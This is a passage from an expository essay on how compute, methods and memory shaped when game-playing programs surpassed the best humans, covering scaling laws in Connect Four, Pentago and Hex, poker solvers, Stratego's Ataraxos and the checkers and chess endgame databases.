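A larger network isn't always the best use of run-time compute. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) compared Connect Four programs that had networks of different sizes but the same amount of compute per move. Larger networks played better up to a point. Beyond that, evaluating each position used so much compute that too little was left for looking ahead.

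### Two games with very different branching factors

In that study, Neumann and Gros mainly wanted to see whether strength grows with compute in the same way in different games. They used AlphaZero's method for Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they need five in a row, and they end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A Connect Four player has at most seven choices on each turn, while a Pentago player can have up to 288.

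Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes, repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. They describe the results with a measure of strength that is easier to interpret than Elo. If two players have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the odds that the first beats the second are *s*₁ to *s*₂. Elo is 400 times the logarithm of this strength, so a straight line on a graph of Elo against the logarithm of compute means that strength grows as a power of compute:

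strength ∝ *C*^α

where α is the number of Elo points gained from ten times the compute, divided by 400.

The exponent α was 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, so doubling the training compute multiplied the odds of winning by 1.46. When compute was plentiful and only the size of the network varied, the exponents were 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. The fortyfold difference in the number of choices between the games had almost no effect on how quickly extra resources improved play.

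Game results can be compared with a simple lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time, and α is 1. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the equivalent, 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase, as a reference for judging how efficiently AI systems use compute. Jones noticed that Hex came close to this model and wondered whether each program was in effect choosing the best from a pool of strategies as large as its compute. Hex programs with twice their opponent's compute won about 70% of games, slightly more than the lottery predicts. Connect Four and Pentago programs with the same advantage won only 59%.

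*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Since there was no opponent, the researchers had two trained programs play the same levels and counted the one with the higher score on each level as the winner.

| Game | Study | Elo points from ten times the training compute | α |
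|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | about 500 | 1.3 |
| Connect Four | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.55 |
| Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.55 |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 0.60 |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 0.56 |

Four of the five figures are close to each other and to the 242 and 246 points that Thompson and colleagues found in the history of chess and Go programs. Little can be concluded from this similarity, because the historical figures reflect better methods as well as better hardware, and the video-game ratings don't come from contests between players. Hex is also a large exception. Neumann and Gros say the reason is unclear, but suggest it could be the game itself or Jones's use of deeper as well as wider networks. They also warn that different training settings could have changed their own exponents.

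The exponents describe how quickly a program improves with more compute, not how much compute it needs to reach the level of a champion, so they don't settle the timing question. Two games with the same exponent can need amounts of compute that differ a millionfold. Jones's lines for different boards have the same slope but start in different places, and the distance between them gives the factor of seven. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, reports that Hilton and colleagues found a similar result for single-player tasks, where harder tasks needed more compute but had the same exponents.

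### Why most positions hardly matter

Neumann and Gros later examined whether these regularities come from how often each position occurs. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they ranked the positions in their programs' games from most to least common. A position's frequency was roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the thousandth position came up about a tenth as often as the hundredth. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and it also describes how often words appear in ordinary text.

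Branching alone can produce something close to this pattern. Suppose a game has seven legal moves in every position, players move at random, and each position can be reached in only one way. The starting position occurs in every game. Each of the seven positions after one move occurs in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 after two moves in a forty-ninth. After *k* moves there are 7ᵏ positions, each with a frequency of 1/7ᵏ and a rank of around 7ᵏ. The rules of real games turn these steps into a smoother line.

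The networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though common positions are no easier. They mostly come early in a game, when nearly everything is still undecided, and a conventional solving program takes longest to solve them. The finding fits a theory that other researchers had proposed for language models, in which a network learns the most frequent tasks first and a larger network also learns rarer ones.

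If this is right, it helps explain why the number of positions in a game is a poor guide to how much computing the game requires. Almost all the extra positions in a larger game are extremely rare, and a program can become very strong without learning anything specific about them.

To test the connection, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly Connect Four programs chose their moves, which changed how often each position occurred. The rate at which strength grew with network size also changed, but the relationship wasn't the simple proportional one the theory predicts. They say there is still no full explanation of how these frequencies determine Elo ratings.

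The same study found that the regularity did not hold in checkers or in Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. In both games, programs improved as their networks grew and then started to get worse. Players remove pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same small set of positions, which become some of the most common in training. In Oware, the largest networks became very accurate about endings, which even a simple search can handle, and lost some of what they had learned about openings. Neumann and Gros think this is probably why the programs got worse, though the evidence from checkers is less clear.

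Oware and Connect Four are the same size by the usual measure, with about 10¹² positions each. Yet larger networks kept improving play in one game until it was almost perfect, and began to weaken play in the other. How a game's lines of play branch and rejoin can matter more than how many positions it has.

Zheng and colleagues found a temporary reversal of this kind in Craftax. At one level of compute a smaller network beat a larger one, apparently because the programs were swapping one skill, fighting enemies, for another, finding the way into a dungeon. A larger network therefore had no advantage, and the smaller one could practise more for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single law can cover every game. Their forecasts for training runs 100 times larger than those used to fit the lines were also modestly too high, by about 80 points in both games.

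### From small boards to chess and Go

A 19×19 Hex board has as many cells as a Go board has points. If Jones's factor of seven held up to that size, perfect play would need 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. The number of arrangements would rise by 134 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the difference between chess and Go. The increase in compute would take 47 years if hardware doubled every 20 months, or 14 years at the six-month doubling of training compute after 2010.

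No one has tested the rule at anything like that scale, and results from seven small boards can't show that the factor stays constant. But the calculation gives a better idea of how strong the timing objection is once programs can learn. Learning shortens the gap from centuries to decades, and the rapid growth in spending shortens it further. Some gap remains, so the size of a game still matters.

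Perfect play is also a much stricter standard than beating a champion. AlphaZero does not play chess or Go perfectly, and its training time differed only 35-fold between them. Human players also find larger games harder, so the level of play needed to beat a champion may fall further below perfection as the game grows. Predicting from Jones's result how much computing a program needs to beat champions would require knowing how human strength changes with board size, which none of these studies measured.

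Neumann and Gros are cautious about extending their results to chess and Go, which have much larger boards and different ways of winning. If their rule applies to those games, DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them, and larger ones would have reached higher ratings in the same training time. DeepMind may have had good reason to keep them small, since a larger network takes longer to judge each position during a match.

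Hex, Connect Four and Pentago also have simple rules and no hidden information. A Craftax player can't see the whole world at once, but no opponent is trying to hide anything from it. In poker, a good decision depends on what the other players might hold and what they can infer from each bet. Adding players doesn't necessarily increase the computing needed for training, as the comparison between Pluribus and Libratus showed.

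## When computers passed the best players in each game

The table lists 13 games in the order in which programs overtook the best human players. If the number of positions in a game determined when this happened, the games would also run from smallest to largest. For poker, the table counts decision points, which are situations as one player sees them, instead of positions.

| Game | Positions | Choices per turn | Hidden information | Year programs passed the best humans | Method |
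|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | 3 | No | 1994 (disputed) | Search and stored endgames |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10 | No | 1997 (perhaps earlier) | Search with a learned scoring formula |
| Chess | 10⁴⁴ to 10⁴⁷ | 35 | No | 1997 or 2006 (disputed) | Search |
| Backgammon | 10²⁰ | 250 | No, but uses dice | 1998 (disputed) | Neural network and self-play |
| Limit poker, two players | 10¹⁴ decision points | up to 3 | Yes | 2008 | Regret minimisation |
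| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ to 10¹⁷² | 250 | No | 2016 or 2017 | Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks |
| No-limit poker, two players | 10¹⁶¹ decision points | thousands | Yes | 2017 | Regret minimisation and search during play |
| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | 92 | No | 2017 (perhaps earlier) | Search |
| Dota 2 | no agreed figure | thousands | Yes | 2019 (restricted version) | Neural network and self-play |
| StarCraft II | no agreed figure | about 10²⁶ | Yes | 2019 (disputed) | Neural network, human games and self-play |
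| Hex | 10⁵⁷ on an 11×11 board | 96 | No | 2020 (large boards) | Search and neural networks |
| Stratego | 10¹¹⁵ | 22 | Yes | 2025 | Neural networks, self-play and search |
| Generals.io | no agreed figure | up to a few thousand | Yes | 2026 | Neural network and self-play |

Tsan-sheng Hsu's lecture slides *Games solved* (2013), on a survey by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002), list sizes for most of these board games. His figures match those in the table for Othello, Hex and shogi, and fall within its ranges for checkers, chess and Go.

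Several of the dates depend on what counts as passing the best humans. In 1998, TD-Gammon lost a 100-game backgammon match to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by eight points. After analysing the games, Davis and its developer both thought the program might have played at a superhuman level, apart from one terrible mistake with the doubling cube. In 2019, AlphaStar's rating put it above 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players, but that doesn't show it could beat the best one. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 champions the same year, but in a version of the game with only 17 of its more than 100 characters.

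### Where the order follows size

Programs using conventional search passed the best humans at checkers, Othello, chess and shogi, in order from the fewest possible positions to the most. But the time between these wins was not proportional to the increase in size. Chess has about 26 orders of magnitude more positions than checkers, and programs passed the best humans at it three years later. The increase from chess to shogi is about as large, but programs took another 20 years to pass the best shogi players.

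The branching factor seems to predict the date better. By the previous section's formula for an ideal search, a program would have to examine about 630 times as many positions to look as far ahead in shogi as Deep Blue did in chess. Hardware that doubles in speed every 20 months takes 15 and a half years to improve that much, which gives a date of late 2012. A shogi program first beat an active professional in an official match in March 2013.

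But the shogi programs won without searching 630 times as many positions. In 2014 the organisers of a match between five programs and five professionals limited each program to a single six-core processor. The programs won four of the five games. One of the winners, Ponanza, examined about three million positions a second, roughly a fortieth of Deep Blue's speed. The calculation gives nearly the right date for the wrong reason, so agreement between hardware trends and a single milestone isn't reliable evidence that hardware explains the milestone.

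A game with more positions is not always harder to solve. Go-moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, has about 10¹⁰⁵ positions on a 15×15 board, far more than shogi. Victor Allis solved it in the 1990s with a program that searched mainly for threats, which a player must answer at once and in one of only a few ways. Othello, with only 10²⁸ positions, remained unsolved until 2023. Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that the size of the tree of decisions needed to settle a game matters more than the number of its positions.

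### Poker: the right move depends on hands the player doesn't hold

Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has 30 orders of magnitude fewer decision points than chess has positions. Yet the University of Alberta's Polaris did not beat a team of professionals until 2008, 11 years after Deep Blue's victory.

Bluffing shows why such a small game was so hard. Suppose the pot holds two chips and a player bets two more. The opponent must pay two chips for a chance to win four. If a fraction *q* of the player's bets are bluffs, and bluffs always lose when called while other bets always win, then calling earns the opponent on average

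4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 2

chips. When fewer than a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent should always fold, and the player's good hands earn nothing extra. When more than a third are bluffs, the opponent should always call. The player is safe from both replies only by bluffing in exactly a third of bets.

A poker program can't decide whether to bluff by looking ahead from its own weak hand, as a chess program looks ahead from a position, because the answer depends on how often it would have bet with a strong hand. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) say the basic difference between poker and games like chess is that in poker the value of a choice depends on what the player would have done in other situations that look the same to the opponent.

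Regret minimisation, which researchers at Alberta and elsewhere introduced for such games in 2007, handles this by repeated self-play. After each round, the program calculates how much better each alternative would have done at each decision. It adds these differences to running totals, called regrets, and plays the alternatives with positive regret more often. In a two-player game, the average of all its strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Polaris used the method in 2008, and by 2015 Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em.

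No-limit hold'em has 147 orders of magnitude more decision points than limit hold'em, mostly because players can bet almost any amount. Yet computers passed the best players at it only nine years after they did at limit. Libratus first worked out a strategy for a simplified game that treats similar bets as the same, then computed a finer strategy for each situation that came up during play. In January 2017 it won a match of 120,000 hands against four professionals. Pluribus, the six-player program of 2019, needed less computing because it looked only a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the hand. Its training took eight days on one 64-core server.

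The poker programs of 2008, 2017 and 2019 each relied on a method published within the previous two years or at about the same time. This suggests that new methods explain the timing much better than steady growth in hardware does.

### Go: no rule for judging a position

By the usual estimates, backgammon and Go have the same branching factor, about 250, but backgammon programs reached world-class strength more than 20 years earlier. The final version of TD-Gammon had a single layer of 160 units between its input and output, and learned from about 1.5 million games against itself. To choose a move, it mostly just compared the positions the current roll allowed, usually about 20. It didn't need to search deeply because even this small network could evaluate a backgammon position well.

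Nobody could write or train anything comparable for Go until the 2010s. In 1990, Allis and colleagues forecast that by 2000 programs would equal the world champion at chess but play Go only at amateur level. In 2000, van den Herik and his co-authors forecast that Go programs would still be at amateur level in 2010. Both Go forecasts were right. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu, the best programs were at 1 dan, the lowest expert amateur grade, in 2010 and at 3 dan in 2011. In March 2012 the program Zen beat a top professional, but only with a head start of four or five stones.

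### Hex: too few people working on it

Jones gives 2020 as the year programs passed the best Hex players, four years after Go, but that date is for large boards. On a 19×19 board, Hex has about as many positions as Go, so programs passed people a few years later than the order by size would suggest. Hex seems to be the clearest exception to that order if the 2020 date is applied to an 11×11 board, which has about 100 orders of magnitude fewer positions than Go, but programs may have passed people at that size earlier.

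Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks both reached Hex later than Go. *Logic-based AI for Interpretable Board Game Winner Prediction with Tsetlin Machine* (2022) describes the leading Hex programs over time. Hexy, which won the first Computer Olympiad for Hex in 2000, used conventional search and combined small patterns of connected cells into larger ones. MoHex brought Monte Carlo tree search to Hex and won in 2009, three years after the method appeared in Go, and versions of it won every Olympiad until 2016. Researchers started applying neural networks to Hex only then, after AlphaGo.

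In one of the first attempts at Hex, Young, Vasan and Hayward (2016) of the University of Alberta trained an 11-layer network for two weeks to play on a 13×13 board without searching ahead, as described in *NeuroHex*. Against the program MoHex, which had one second per move, the network won 20.4% of games when it went first and 2.1% when it went second. They thought longer training might improve it further.

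Jones describes researchers' attention to Hex as sustained, so "little attention" needs qualifying. But that attention was small in scale, and no company put as much effort into Hex as DeepMind put into AlphaGo.

### Checkers: one exceptional champion

The date a program passes the best human player can depend on how strong that one player is. By 1990 the checkers program Chinook had earned the right to challenge for the world title, which suggests it was already stronger than nearly every human player. But the champion, Marion Tinsley, beat it in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In their 1994 rematch, they drew the first six games before Tinsley resigned the match because of poor health. Against an ordinary champion, Chinook might have won the title several years earlier on slower hardware.

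Human players can also improve. Logistello, an Othello program, won all six games against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in 1997. Michael Buro, who wrote Logistello, found that an earlier program was mediocre by the human standards of 1997, though its developers had thought it was among the best players in the world. He suggested that people had improved a great deal in the meantime and that the developers had overrated their program.

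### Ataraxos and DeepNash

Stratego is a board game with hidden information and a very large number of possible positions. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn what an opposing piece is only when it fights. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego army can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. The best poker methods depend on tracking every hand an opponent might hold, which is impossible with this many arrangements.

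DeepMind published its Stratego program, DeepNash, in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, the project involved dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but the program did not reach the level of the best humans. Their program, Ataraxos, reached that level in 2025 for a few thousand dollars.

Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces, another to choose moves and a third to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. The first two learn through self-play. In games with hidden information, self-play easily cycles through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches to paper to beat rock, then to scissors to beat paper, then back to rock. To prevent this, training at first makes large changes to the program's strategy while pulling it towards random play. Later, the pull weakens and the changes get smaller, so the strategy stabilizes.

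During a game, the third network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. Ataraxos plays out each candidate move from these arrangements, up to 40 turns ahead, and averages its estimates of the result. It then raises the probabilities of the better moves and picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Each move took about 1.3 seconds.

In the main test, Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and topped the rankings for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. The series was a demanding test because it lasted three weeks, during which Niemeijer could look for weaknesses while the program stayed the same. He also earned $100 for each win. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who helped develop DeepNash, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos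 won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

Training the networks that play the game took a week on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The network that guesses hidden pieces took another four days on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues estimate that their main training run used about a 500th as much computing as DeepNash's, a 30th as many games and a 100th as many training examples.

That estimate comes from a rival team. Cheaper chips must explain some of the difference in cost, but they can't explain the difference in training examples. If cost rises in proportion to the number of examples, better learning accounts for a factor of 100, which leaves only a factor of five for cheaper chips, faster code and any differences between the networks.

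The same techniques then produced a small cluster of results in games that have little in common except hidden information. Versions of Ataraxos beat three players who had each won multiple world championships at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. They also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where the two-player record took about a hundredth of the compute used for the previous one. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, they beat the best existing programs.

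### Generals.io on four graphics processors

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player spreads an army across a grid of up to 23×23 cells and tries to capture the opponent's base. Players see only the cells they own and those next to them, and they move at the same time, twice a second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for the two-player version in seven days on four graphics processors. The program ran on a laptop during play.

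The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public server, where it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. Human play is probably weaker than in chess or Go, because the game has only several thousand players and little history of professional competition. The half-second turns may also suit a program better than a person.

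AlphaStar had learned from human games and then trained against a league of opponents with different roles. OpenAI Five had trained for about ten months, playing against its own earlier versions and receiving frequent rewards that people had designed. The Generals.io program played only against its current self and learned only from who won.

Greater compute helped make this simplicity possible. Straka and colleagues compared their approach with one that also rewards a player for progress during the game. The programs with the extra rewards led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours on one processor, and by 90 points after 48 hours. The final program trained on about ten times as many turns, and the researchers suspect the advantage would keep shrinking. That supports Sutton's argument that extra computation eventually makes up for a lack of built-in human guidance.

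Better software and better hardware contributed about equally to the speed of the simulator the researchers used for training. On the same ordinary processor, it ran about 78 times as fast as the simulator two of them had used for an earlier program. Moving it to a graphics processor sped it up by another factor of 63, for a total of about 4,900. But the two gains are not fully separate, because the researchers had rewritten the simulator partly so that it could run on a graphics processor, which the old version could not do.

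### What small budgets mean for the hardware account

If hardware explained these results, the last games in which computers beat the best players should be the ones that need the most compute. Stratego and Generals.io do not fit that pattern. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Ataraxos used, so its main training run took no more than 10²² operations. If the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, as Epoch AI often assumed for older systems, the figure is 10²¹, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaGo and a hundredth of its estimate for AlphaStar. A leading laboratory could therefore have supplied the compute for Ataraxos in 2016, and certainly by 2019, but it didn't have the method, part of which dates from 2023.

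Chip prices still affected who could try. If price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the period since 2023, a calculation that cost $5,000 in 2025 would have cost about $180,000 in 2016. DeepMind could easily have paid that, but few university groups could have paid it even once, and developing a new method takes many runs. Cheaper hardware probably helped more by allowing more attempts than by making the final run possible.

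Hardware seems to have set the earliest date at which computers could pass the best players in most of these games, but they often did so years later. Ataraxos arrived late, but it still would not have been practical in 1997.

### From amateur to champion

The dates in the table are hard to interpret because chess programs took decades to go from weak to unbeatable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that they took about 49 years to cross the whole human range. It starts with a 1957 program rated about 800, a beginner's level, although the source for that rating is poor. It ends in 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 passed Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating. Deep Blue's win in 1997 doesn't establish an earlier date, because one six-game match can't show that it was the stronger player overall.

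Programs for home computers give a better record of later progress in chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a rating of 1631 in 1984, slightly above the average player, and shows such programs passing the best humans 21 years later, in 2005. Progress was also steady. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the largest jump between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and was equal to only four years of normal progress.

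Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to the top. They had passed beginner level by 1987 and reached the top in 2017. The climb from 1 dan amateur level, where they were in 2010, to champion took only six or seven years. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and by October a new version was winning 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. Chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, so they needed more than eight years to gain as much.

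Programs crossed the range of human skill faster still in image recognition. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet. But that range is much narrower, because the "experts" had only practised the test for a while rather than devoting their lives to it.

At 43 points a year, a chess program takes eight years to get from 2500, roughly grandmaster level, to 2850. Choosing a different human opponent can therefore shift the date by eight years, longer than the period from 2015 to 2019.

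### Did the laboratories' choices create the bunching?

Five of the 13 games have dates from 2016 to 2019: Go, no-limit poker, shogi, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. If 13 dates fell at random between 1994 and 2026, at least one four-year period would contain five or more of them about a third of the time, so the table alone is weak evidence that anything unusual happened in those years.

A similar cluster of wins came in the 1990s. Programs beat the champions of checkers, Othello and chess between 1994 and 1997, and in 1998 a Scrabble program called Maven beat a team of the world champion and the runner-up by six games to three. None of these programs used deep learning. The dates also depend on when somebody arranged a match. Before Logistello beat the Othello champion, no reigning champion had played a computer for 17 years, and many people had long assumed that programs were better. A single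 American AI conference in 1998 hosted exhibition matches in backgammon, Scrabble and bridge.

Shogi shows the same effect in reverse. The Japan Shogi Association banned professionals from playing computers in 2005 and made few exceptions over the next several years. In 2017, a program finally played the holder of the Meijin title, one of the highest in the game, and won. Without the ban, that win might well have come too early to belong to the later cluster.

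Companies chose three of the five games in that cluster. DeepMind picked Go and StarCraft II, and OpenAI picked Dota 2. Without those three, the table has ten games, and only two of them, no-limit poker and shogi, fall between 2015 and 2019. Researchers also shift their attention from game to game, and Plaat recalls that the field turned from chess to Go as its next great test after Deep Blue's victory. Without two rich companies looking for impressive demonstrations at the same time, the results in these three games would probably have come later and further apart.

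The companies picked these games because they thought neural networks and large computers had brought them within reach, so the cluster still partly reflects progress in methods and hardware. Money wasn't enough by itself, as the example of DeepNash shows.

Announcements can also distort the dates. DeepMind's 2022 paper on DeepNash was titled *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning*. Stratego would appear three years too early, and closer to the cluster, in a table compiled from such titles.

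## What memory and storage contributed

The comparisons so far have mostly measured hardware by the number of operations it performs, but memory and disk space grew as well. Programs have used them to store the results of solved positions, to store training examples, and to hold a neural network while it runs. The timing objection is strongest for stored positions, because a table with an entry for every position has to grow as fast as the number of positions.

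### Databases built backwards from finished games

An endgame database gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. To build one for chess, a program lists all the positions with a given set of pieces and marks those where Black is in checkmate. It then marks every position where White can move into a marked position, and next every position where all of Black's moves lead to a marked position. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new. The marked positions are wins for White. The program finds Black's wins in the same way, and the remaining positions are draws.

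A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller databases before it can start on a larger one. The table gives sizes for Syzygy, a widely used format. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that it was more compact than three alternatives but the slowest for lookups.

| Pieces on the board | Chess positions | Disk space |
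|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

The number of possible positions roughly determined when chess endgame databases were completed. Programmers had finished the six-piece databases by 2005. There are 112 times as many seven-piece positions, and hardware that doubles every 20 months takes just over 11 years to grow that much, which gives an estimate of 2016. A Moscow team finished nearly all of the seven-piece databases in 2012, and two other programmers completed a full set in 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the 2018 work took five months and used a machine with more than a terabyte of memory.

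Nobody has finished the eight-piece databases. In the forum discussion *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (May 2026), Koistinen estimated that White's wins could be computed in about three years using 150 disks of 24 TB each, but another member called the assumed speed far too optimistic. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set that covers 1.3% of the eight-piece positions and fills about 69 TB. The set includes only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way. These make up about half of the eight-piece endings in real games, so a small share of the positions accounts for much of actual play, as in Connect Four.

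A table of all 10⁴⁴ chess positions, compressed as well as the seven-piece set, would need about 10⁴² bytes. If disk space doubled every 20 months, reaching that capacity would take about 160 years from 2018. Chess programs have already surpassed the best humans without such a table, and even the largest endgame databases add little to their strength.

### Solving checkers took both storage and search

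Endgame databases mattered much more in checkers, where players must capture whenever they can, so the board empties quickly. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started building them for its program Chinook in 1989. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) reports that when the work began, 32 MB was a lot of memory and one-gigabyte disks were new and very expensive. There are 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces, which would have filled 444 of those disks at one byte per position.

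The group fitted them into 5.6 GB. It stored only whether each position was a win, a loss or a draw, and left out the result wherever either side could capture, because a program can work out those results by trying the moves and looking up the positions that follow. It then replaced long runs of identical results with a code for their length. This kind of compression saves disk space but requires extra calculation during play.

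According to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), the eight-piece database took from 1989 to 1996, though the earlier paper has it finished in 1993. The group then stopped because, as Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum (*Checkers, Solved!*, 2007), there wasn't enough processing power or memory to go further. When the group resumed work in 2001, it recomputed the eight-piece database in a month. By 2005 it had extended the database to ten pieces, storing 39 trillion positions in 237 GB.

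The rest of the proof worked forwards from the start of the game until each line of play reached a position in the database. This required searching roughly 10¹⁴ positions, with an average of 50 computers running continuously over the final year. *Checkers Is Solved* estimates what each resource would have had to do alone:

- With storage alone, the database would have to cover all 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Even with excellent compression it would take about 10¹⁸ bytes, four million times as much as the real one.
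- With search alone, the computers would have to examine about 10²¹ positions, even on very generous assumptions. That is ten million times as many as they did.

The pause and restart are what the hardware view predicts, since the group already knew how to build the databases and had to wait for better machines. But the forward search also relied on methods from 1994 and 2002, so methods had improved as well as hardware.

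Connect Four shows how much the method can affect the memory a problem needs. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). Two people solved it independently in 1988, but a complete table of results still seemed out of reach. Böck (2025) then produced an 89.6 GB table in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. An earlier team had estimated that its method would need 93 days on a machine with 192 GB.

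Böck's program handles whole sets of positions at once. It describes each set as a branching series of yes-or-no questions, so positions with the same answers can share parts of the description. The older way of describing a board used 85 questions and ran out of memory. Böck's uses 50, because one question per cell is enough once the program has marked the lowest empty cell in each column.

### Cepheus: 262 terabytes reduced to 11

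Two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers, but the University of Alberta's program Cepheus did not solve it until 2015, eight years after checkers was solved. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) call the game "essentially" solved in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. A perfect opponent could still beat Cepheus, but would win on average less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably distinguish that amount from zero.

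The game has 319 trillion decision points. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same reduces this to 13.8 trillion, which is still more than 300 times as many as in any previously solved poker game. Regret minimisation stores running totals for every option at every decision point, along with the strategy computed so far. At four bytes per number, Cepheus would have needed 262 TB.

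The researchers had a cluster of 200 machines, each with 24 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a one-terabyte disk. In total, the cluster had 6.4 TB of memory and 200 TB of disk, too little to hold the uncompressed numbers even on disk. The researchers rounded them to whole numbers, arranged similar hands next to each other, and stored only how far each number differed from a prediction based on its neighbours. This made the data about 13 times smaller.

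Compression alone would have left about 20 TB. The actual total was 10.9 TB because the researchers also discarded the average of all the program's past strategies. Older versions of regret minimisation need that average because their latest strategy may never converge, but in Cepheus the latest strategy turned out to be better than the average.

Even 10.9 TB was too much for the cluster's memory, so the disks were essential. Each held a thousand times as much as the expensive new disks of Chinook's early years. Disks are slow, but each machine loaded the next part of the game while working on the current one, so waiting for disks added only about 5% to the running time.

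The program also needed a faster algorithm, CFR+, which a hobbyist discovered, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Suppose an option has done badly and its running total is −100, but then the opponent's play changes and the option gains five points a round. The older method doesn't use it for 20 rounds, until the total is back to zero. CFR+ never lets a total fall below zero, so it starts using the option again after one round.

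CFR+ has the same theoretical guarantee as the older method, so the evidence that it is faster comes from experiments. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues found that CFR+ took 343 rounds to reach a set standard on a simple coin-matching game, compared with 3,539 for the older method. On larger random games it took 83 rounds instead of 510. CFR+ also suits compressed data because it works through the whole game in order. The fastest older versions update scattered parts of the game, so they would have to unpack a large block of data to change a few numbers.

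Cepheus ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 cores, equivalent to 900 years on a single core. Tammelin (2014) reports in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* that CFR+ is typically at least ten times faster than its predecessors. Without it, the researchers would have needed nearly two years on the same cluster, or could have waited five and a half years for hardware ten times as fast. CFR+ was therefore necessary for a solution in 2015, but probably not for one by the early 2020s.

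Over a longer period, methods made a larger difference. In 2005 the largest solved poker game had 3.9 million decision points, so the size of solved games grew 3.5-million-fold in ten years. Hardware doubling every 20 months grows only 64-fold in that time. A larger cluster must explain part of the rest, but switching to a method whose memory use grows more slowly was also important. The 2005 method needed memory in proportion to the square of the number of decision points, while regret minimisation needs it in direct proportion. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) later introduced a version of regret minimisation that beat CFR+ in every game tested.

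All this storage went into solving limit hold'em, which the program Polaris had already played well enough to beat professionals in 2008. A perfect opponent could have won 235 thousandths of the larger compulsory bet per hand from Polaris, over 200 times as much as from Cepheus. But when the two programs played each other, Polaris lost only 22 thousandths per hand. Polaris could beat professionals without being close to a full solution because opponents rarely found the large weaknesses in its strategy.

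### Did new collections of data set the dates?

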